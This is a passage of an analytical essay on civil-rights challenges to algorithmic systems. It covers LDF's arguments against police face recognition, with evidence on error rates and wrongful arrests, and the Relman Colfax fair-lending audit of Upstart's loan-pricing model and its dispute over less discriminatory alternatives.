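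Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board, objected that Axon had gone ahead without public debate or published evidence of improvement. He and seven other members had resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for a drone armed with a Taser. In Edmonton, a fault stopped the matching for a week, and the province's privacy regulator said it had not approved the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police replied that they only had to submit an assessment. The chair of the city's police commission said he expected them to report on the trial before going further.

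Axon has not announced a general launch. In October 2026 it unveiled a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement, Axon (2026), does not mention face recognition but promises room for future AI features.

### Reform before technology

Ifill spoke about face recognition again on 16 October 2018, at the annual symposium of the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University. According to Quartz's *Algorithms can't fix societal problems—and often amplify them* (2018), she said that Americans talk about AI as if it were developing in a separate universe from the one with inequality and discrimination. She wanted the authorities to fix bias in policing and criminal justice before spending tax money on technology.

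Ifill's example was the New York police's gang database. She argued that bias would be inevitable if officers used face recognition alongside it, because the people in it were overwhelmingly people of colour. It listed more than 17,000 people in 2018. The city's Department of Investigation reported in 2023 that the database listed about 16,000 people, of whom 99 per cent were Black or Hispanic, compared with about half of the city's population. Officers can add people who have no conviction, based partly on their social-media posts or the people they associate with.

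This objection would hold even if the system were perfectly accurate. If a white man and a Black man commit the same robbery on camera, and only the Black man is in the database, the police will identify only him. The police say their face searches normally use arrest and parole photographs, not the gang database, but the same reasoning applies to any list that past policing has shaped.

Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, gave a similar example at the symposium. A Pennsylvania county used software to help staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect. People reported Black and biracial families 350 per cent more often than white families, so more of those families would face investigation even if the screening treated every report alike.

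Defenders of the gang database reply that gang violence is concentrated in the same communities, so an accurate list would also be unequal. This is a reasonable defence of a carefully kept list, but it does not justify listing someone because of his friends. The robber in the example has little cause to complain, but his innocent neighbours have more, because the police watch and search them more than people elsewhere. In 2025, three years after Ifill left, LDF joined other legal groups in suing the city over the database.

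Her argument has less force when the database covers almost everybody. Robert Williams's photograph came from a driving licence, which people of every race hold. LDF also objects to searches of licence photographs, because they let police search millions of people's faces without their knowledge. The two objections conflict, since a database narrow enough to leave most people out repeats the pattern of past policing.

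Ifill's point about tax money also relates to Title VI, the law she had invoked in the spring. *Written Statement of Katie Kinsey* (Kinsey, 2024) reports that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, received $15 million in federal grants through 2014 for a face recognition system that hundreds of agencies can use. Title VI applies to the office because it received those grants.

### LDF's call for a ban

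On 20 July 2021, a week after Williams testified to a House subcommittee, LDF wrote to the subcommittee's leaders that law-enforcement agencies "should not be authorized to use facial recognition technology". The 2018 letter had ruled out only real-time use on body cameras. In 2020 the coalition had adopted the principle that some surveillance tools should never be used, and LDF, still led by Ifill, was now applying it to all police face recognition.

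LDF pointed to false matches and to the lack of federal rules on what further evidence police need before making an arrest. It added that the technology would be too dangerous even if it identified people of every race accurately. In August 2020 New York police had used it to identify Derrick Ingram, a Black activist who had led a protest in June. More than 50 officers surrounded his apartment, and the assault charge against him eventually failed. The software had identified the right man, so the case supports LDF's point that accurate face recognition can also be dangerous. If police can identify anyone in a crowd, people may stay away from protests.

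LDF also relied on a recent Fourth Circuit decision that Baltimore's aerial surveillance was unconstitutional. The decision is a good argument against a network of cameras that follows people all day, but a weaker one against a single search for a robbery suspect, which does not track anyone's movements.

After Ifill left, LDF (2024) still called a ban the best option in testimony on a Maryland bill, but now also proposed conditions in case legislators disagreed. Under these conditions, police could not use the technology on protesters, for instance. They could use only software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body, had tested and that had a true-positive rate of at least 98 per cent in every demographic group.

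The last condition does not address LDF's worry that the software might wrongly suggest innocent people as matches. It concerns the true-positive rate, which measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Lowering the minimum similarity score can raise both the true-positive and false-positive rates, so a limit on false positives would have protected innocent people better. That year Maryland passed a law that allows searches for certain serious crimes but bars police from arresting someone on the basis of a match alone.

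### Error rates since 2019

LDF took its main error figures from NIST tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, published in December 2019. It told Congress that some algorithms might misidentify Black and Asian people ten to 100 times as often as white men. That range came from one-to-one comparisons, whereas police run one-to-many searches. In those searches, NIST found more false positives for Black women, but some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference between groups.

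Those tests are now seven years old, and the best software has improved, but police images remain a problem. Kinsey, then at the Policing Project, told the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2024 that nobody had published an independent test of face recognition as police use it, with their own images and staff. She cited NIST's finding that on poor-quality images even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20 per cent.

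Results published in Britain in December 2025 come closer to police practice. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police used to search their national database. At a low minimum match score, it produced false positives in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent.

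The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in tests. But police leaders had known of the problem since 2024. They ordered forces to use a higher minimum score, but withdrew it a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The best systems may treat groups almost equally, but a police force may not own one, or may prefer a setting that makes more mistakes.

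### Leads and wrongful arrests

Police forces usually answer that a match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that detectives must find evidence before they arrest anyone. An Ottawa police paper states that a result "is not evidence by itself" (Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*). Kinsey accepted that searches had helped to identify Capitol rioters and might help to clear innocent suspects, though she said the evidence consisted of isolated examples.

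Known mistakes are few compared with the number of searches. By February 2024 LDF knew of six people whom police had falsely accused after a face search, all of them Black. The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and more have come to light since. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests after face searches in their first five and a half years of using the technology. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because police often do not disclose a search and most defendants plead guilty before anyone examines how detectives found them.

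LDF's reply to the police is that written rules do not protect people. In an undated newsletter, it argued that agencies often ignore their own protocols and face few consequences, so legislatures should ban police use instead of adding more training and transparency standards. The Post's investigation supports the claim that agencies ignore their protocols. It found that 15 police departments had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies.

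An officer who follows the rules can still identify the wrong person, because a common way to check a match is to show the photograph to a witness. The software selected that photograph because it resembles the culprit, so the witness is likely to pick it too. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, another Black man, after a face search and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

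In both Williams cases, the software supplied a lookalike for an eyewitness to choose. Eyewitnesses have helped to convict many innocent people, so defenders could say that the alternative to the software is also unreliable, as Kleinberg and colleagues said about judges. That argument would be stronger if the software replaced the eyewitness.

This evidence makes a strong case against real-time alerts to armed officers and against arrests based on a match and a line-up. It makes a weaker case for banning police from ever searching for a murderer's face when they have other evidence to test the result. A ban would be easier to enforce but would leave some serious crimes unsolved, and nobody has good data on how many.

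Robert Williams sued Detroit, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop its police arresting people on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. His main claim was that police had arrested him without probable cause, in breach of the Fourth Amendment. Unlike a private claim under Title VI, this claim did not require him to prove that anyone had discriminated on purpose.

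## The audit of Upstart's lending model

The civil-rights coalition first asked for independent review of automated decisions in 2014. On 1 December 2020, six weeks after signing the coalition's new principles, LDF obtained such a review by agreement, without a lawsuit. It covered the lending algorithm of Upstart, a Californian company whose software assesses personal-loan applicants for banks.

Upstart's model uses more than 1,500 variables to predict whether an applicant will default or repay early. Another program converts the prediction into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if at least one partner bank lends at that rate. The outside monitor, the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax, published four reports under the title *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

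### The dispute over schools

Lenders usually rely on credit history, which works against people who have had little chance to borrow. Upstart tried to reach them by also considering information such as their education. In tests it reported to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, its model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at interest rates 16 per cent lower, with similar gains for every racial group. The bureau did not repeat the tests. Relman Colfax pointed out that a model can approve more people of every race and still widen the gap between races.

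In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), a non-profit that campaigns for people with student debt, published a report called *Educational Redlining*. The SBPC had asked Upstart for quotes on a $30,000 loan to a 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

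Upstart replied that SBPC had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, during which both Upstart's model and the credit report behind the quotes had changed. SBPC disputed Upstart's claim that these changes explained about half of the price differences, and even if the claim was right, the other half remained.

Upstart then told a group of Democratic senators that it sorted about 2,700 schools into eight tiers, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores. More than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. In July LDF and SBPC wrote to the company that the tiers caused an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers. They argued that test scores show racial gaps unrelated to merit and hardly predict grades or graduation. The claim about grades is too strong, since many studies find that the scores do predict them. LDF's better argument was that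 the tiers judged applicants partly by their classmates' scores.

Upstart changed the system that summer, before any testing began. It stopped using test scores and grouped schools by the average income of their graduates. Because that measure could also put Black colleges at a disadvantage, the company adjusted the figures for what it called minority-serving institutions, where at least 80 per cent of students belong to the same minority group. It now compares each of these schools with the average for the group. If a Black college's graduates earn 10 per cent more than that average, the model treats it like any other school whose graduates earn 10 per cent above the norm.

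The adjustment depends on the school's racial make-up, not the applicant's, so a white graduate of Howard benefits as much as a Black one. It also misses many colleges that federal law counts as Hispanic-serving, because the law requires only a quarter of students to be Hispanic, far below Upstart's threshold. The monitor tested the model only after these changes, so nobody knows how much they helped.

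### The agreement

LDF made the agreement under Ifill's leadership, but two staff lawyers, Ashok Chandran and Liliana Zaragoza, gave its comments in the announcement (LDF, 2020). Chandran, who signed the agreement, hoped it would remove any racial bias from Upstart's algorithm and lead to clearer standards for other lenders.

LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to open its data to the monitor and pay up to $1.75 million for the work, whatever the results. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. LDF and SBPC promised not to sue Upstart under the fair-lending laws while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two groups could end the agreement and sue for discrimination, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart adopt the recommendation.

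The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific results on any test. LDF had secured the kind of access that Ifill had described as missing when she spoke about how hard it is to prove bias in software, but the public would not see some of the most important numbers.

### Testing for stand-ins for race

Lenders do not usually know the race of people who apply for personal loans, so the monitor used estimates based on surname and neighbourhood. If an applicant had an estimated 50 per cent chance of being Black and a 50 per cent chance of being white, the monitor counted that applicant as half a person in each group.

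The monitor, Relman Colfax, first looked for disparate treatment. A lender's model may not use race or any variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because of its link with race. The monitor trained simpler models to predict borrowers' race from Upstart's variables and scored them on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guesses in proportion to each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434. With Upstart's variables, the two main models scored 0.495 and 0.480, which the monitor considered too small a gain to matter. No single variable stood out as a predictor of race.

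The variables were much more predictive of age, raising the score for guessing whether a borrower was 62 or older from 0.062 to as much as 0.557. The monitor then retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers. The variables most closely linked to age still improved its predictions, so their value could not have come only from distinguishing older borrowers from younger ones.

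These tests are seriously limited because Upstart's model combines its variables in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. A combination could act as a stand-in for race even if no single variable in it does. The monitor found no quantitative evidence of close stand-ins but said it could not rule them out.

### The three-step test

A model with no proxies for race can still have a disparate impact. The monitor tested Upstart's model using the three steps in HUD's 2013 housing rule, looking first for a harmful effect, then for a legitimate business need, and then for a less discriminatory alternative.

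For approvals, the monitor measured the first step with the adverse impact ratio, which is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a hypothetical lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 51 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 51 divided by 60, or 0.85. That is above 0.80, the warning level under the older "four-fifths" rule of thumb from employment law, but below the monitor's threshold of 0.90.

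Relman Colfax gave two reasons for the stricter threshold of 0.90. A lender can change a model and predict the effect on defaults and approvals fairly precisely, which is much harder with a job interview, so it is reasonable to look for improvements even when the gap is smaller. Many financial institutions also use 0.90 in their own tests. The monitor still wanted some threshold, because without one a trivial loss for another group could block a large improvement. It gave the hypothetical example of a new model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98, which it would accept.

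For interest rates, the monitor divided the gap between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants. It treated a result above 0.30 as significant. If the standard deviation were six percentage points, for example, a gap of more than 1.8 points would count as significant.

The monitor did not adjust the results for credit scores or other signs of creditworthiness. The second and third steps deal with an objection Upstart's defenders could raise, that a raw gap may only reflect real differences in risk. If the monitor had assumed at the start that every credit measure was justified, it could not have found out whether a fairer measure would work as well.

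### Approval gaps and a fairer model

In the first quarter of 2021, women and Black applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic and Asian applicants and people over 62 had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. Relman Colfax again found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in the third quarter of 2021, as did Upstart's own analysis for early 2022. By then, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate than their comparison group, but their ratio was not below 0.90. The public versions omit the ratios, so readers cannot tell how far below 0.90 the ratio for Black applicants was.

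Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but none of these gaps exceeded 0.30. A bank that won't lend above a certain rate rejects applicants whom another bank would accept at a higher rate, so a gap in interest rates at one bank can become a gap in approvals at another.

These findings did not prove that Upstart had broken the law, and the monitor said it often found such gaps in other lenders' models. The monitor assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate need and moved on to the third step. It trained many versions of the model with different variables removed and different settings, then measured each version's accuracy and racial gap. It would not recommend a version that was meaningfully less accurate or that created a significant new gap for another protected group.

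One version of the model, Model 2, narrowed the gap for Black applicants but increased the average prediction error by 4.8 points on Upstart's scale. Another, Model 4, brought every group to at least 0.90 but increased the error by 15.3 points. The monitor set its limit at 10 points, so it would probably have recommended Model 2 and not Model 4.

The monitor also estimated the financial effect of switching to Model 2, assuming that Upstart's existing model predicted borrowers' behaviour perfectly. The number of accepted loans would rise by 3.7 per cent, which would bring Upstart more fees, but the expected profit of the banks and investors who fund the loans would fall by about 3.6 per cent. The real loss might be smaller, because the existing model tended to predict too many defaults. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default, which suggests that most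 of the lost accuracy concerned early repayment. This weakens the worry that a fairer model would give people loans they could not repay.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 was already out of date. The monitor asked the company to search for alternatives in the same way at each future update and adopt any that met the conditions.

According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, SBPC's director, Mike Pierce, said the model "appears to discriminate against its Black customers", while Upstart's Nat Hoopes said there was "no finding of unfair discrimination". Hoopes was right that there was no such finding, but a significant gap together with a workable alternative is what a plaintiff would try to prove in a disparate-impact case.

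### The impasse

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the one on how to decide when a fairer model was accurate enough to adopt.

To test a model, Upstart divides its data on past borrowers into equal parts. It trains the model on all the parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The monitor used the variation in error between tests to work out a range in which the existing model's average error would fall about 68 per cent of the time, and would accept an alternative whose average error was within that range. Upstart instead runs both models on the same parts, takes the difference in their errors each time, and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.

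The invented errors below show how the same model can pass one test and fail the other. A lower error is better.

| Test | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The existing model's errors vary widely, which gives a range of about seven points on either side of its average of 500. The alternative's average of 505 is inside that range, so it passes the monitor's test. But the alternative does worse every time, by four to six points. Chance would hardly ever produce such a consistent difference, so the alternative fails Upstart's test.

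Upstart argued that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors who supply the money are highly sensitive to errors in predicting risk. It considered the monitor's method statistically unsound and said the method would make its models unacceptably less accurate.

The monitor replied that a consistent difference can be too small to matter in practice. To test this, it trained a baseline model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had used later data to choose which variables to leave out of the fairer model.

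Relman Colfax, the monitor, also warned that even an elaborate testing programme may become "window-dressing" if a lender rejects every alternative that scores lower than its existing model. Engineers build the existing model to score as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score a little worse on it. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

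Upstart's method is better for finding out which of two models is more accurate. But the legal question is whether the fairer model would serve the lender's needs, and the monitor's reasoning fits that question better. The monitor's range also has a weakness, because it depends on the amount of testing and not on the consequences of an error. The monitor calculated that running 15 tests instead of five would shrink the range from 10 points to about five points, though it thought that was probably too narrow. Upstart also normally requires an improvement of at least one point before it updates its model, which suggests that 4.8 points matter to it. Some lenders decide in advance how much accuracy they can accept losing, for example 5 per cent on a standard measure. Both sides could defend such a limit more easily, provided that the lender also applied it to its other decisions.

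The monitor conceded that a court might disagree with it and require an alternative to be as accurate as the existing model. Some judges have said an alternative must be "equally effective", while others have asked only whether it would serve the lender's legitimate needs. The monitor knew of no case that applied either standard to a comparison like this one. It added that a court might go further than the monitor had and require a lender to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

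The parties looked for a way around the problem, and Upstart proposed a special credit programme, which the law allowed at the time. The programme would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, whom Upstart would identify by neighbourhood. LDF, SBPC and the monitor decided they were not in a position to endorse it. The work ended on 27 March 2024, two years after Ifill had left LDF.

### After the audit

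All the parties agreed to the final recommendations that every lender should test its models regularly, regulators should explain which methods they accept, and lenders should publish data on personal loans as they already do on mortgages. In the closing statement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), Chandran said the outcome showed the need for more guidance from regulators. Hoopes said the monitor had confirmed that the model contained no variables that "implicate race, national origin, sex, or age". This overstated the finding, since the monitor had said that it could not rule out stand-ins for these traits and that some variables did predict age.

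The guidance did not come. In 2023 an official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau called rigorous searches for less discriminatory alternatives a critical part of complying with the law. Under bureau rules in effect since July 2026, however, the credit statute does not cover disparate impact. A lender in Upstart's position now has much less reason to fear a federal regulator if it rejects a fairer model.

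On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a settlement under state law with the student loan company Earnest Operations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). She alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Earnest's models had also used information about applicants' schools, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*. They used the cohort default rate, which is the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. As early as 2012, federal regulators had criticised lenders for using this rate. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) adds that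 the state also objected to "knockout rules", which reject an applicant automatically.

The settlement took the place of a court order, so no judge ruled on the allegations or on how much accuracy a lender must give up. But the settlement requires Earnest to set up and maintain a detailed system for overseeing its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Earnest will have to answer to the attorney general if it breaks the settlement's terms, whereas LDF could not have forced Upstart to follow the monitor's advice.
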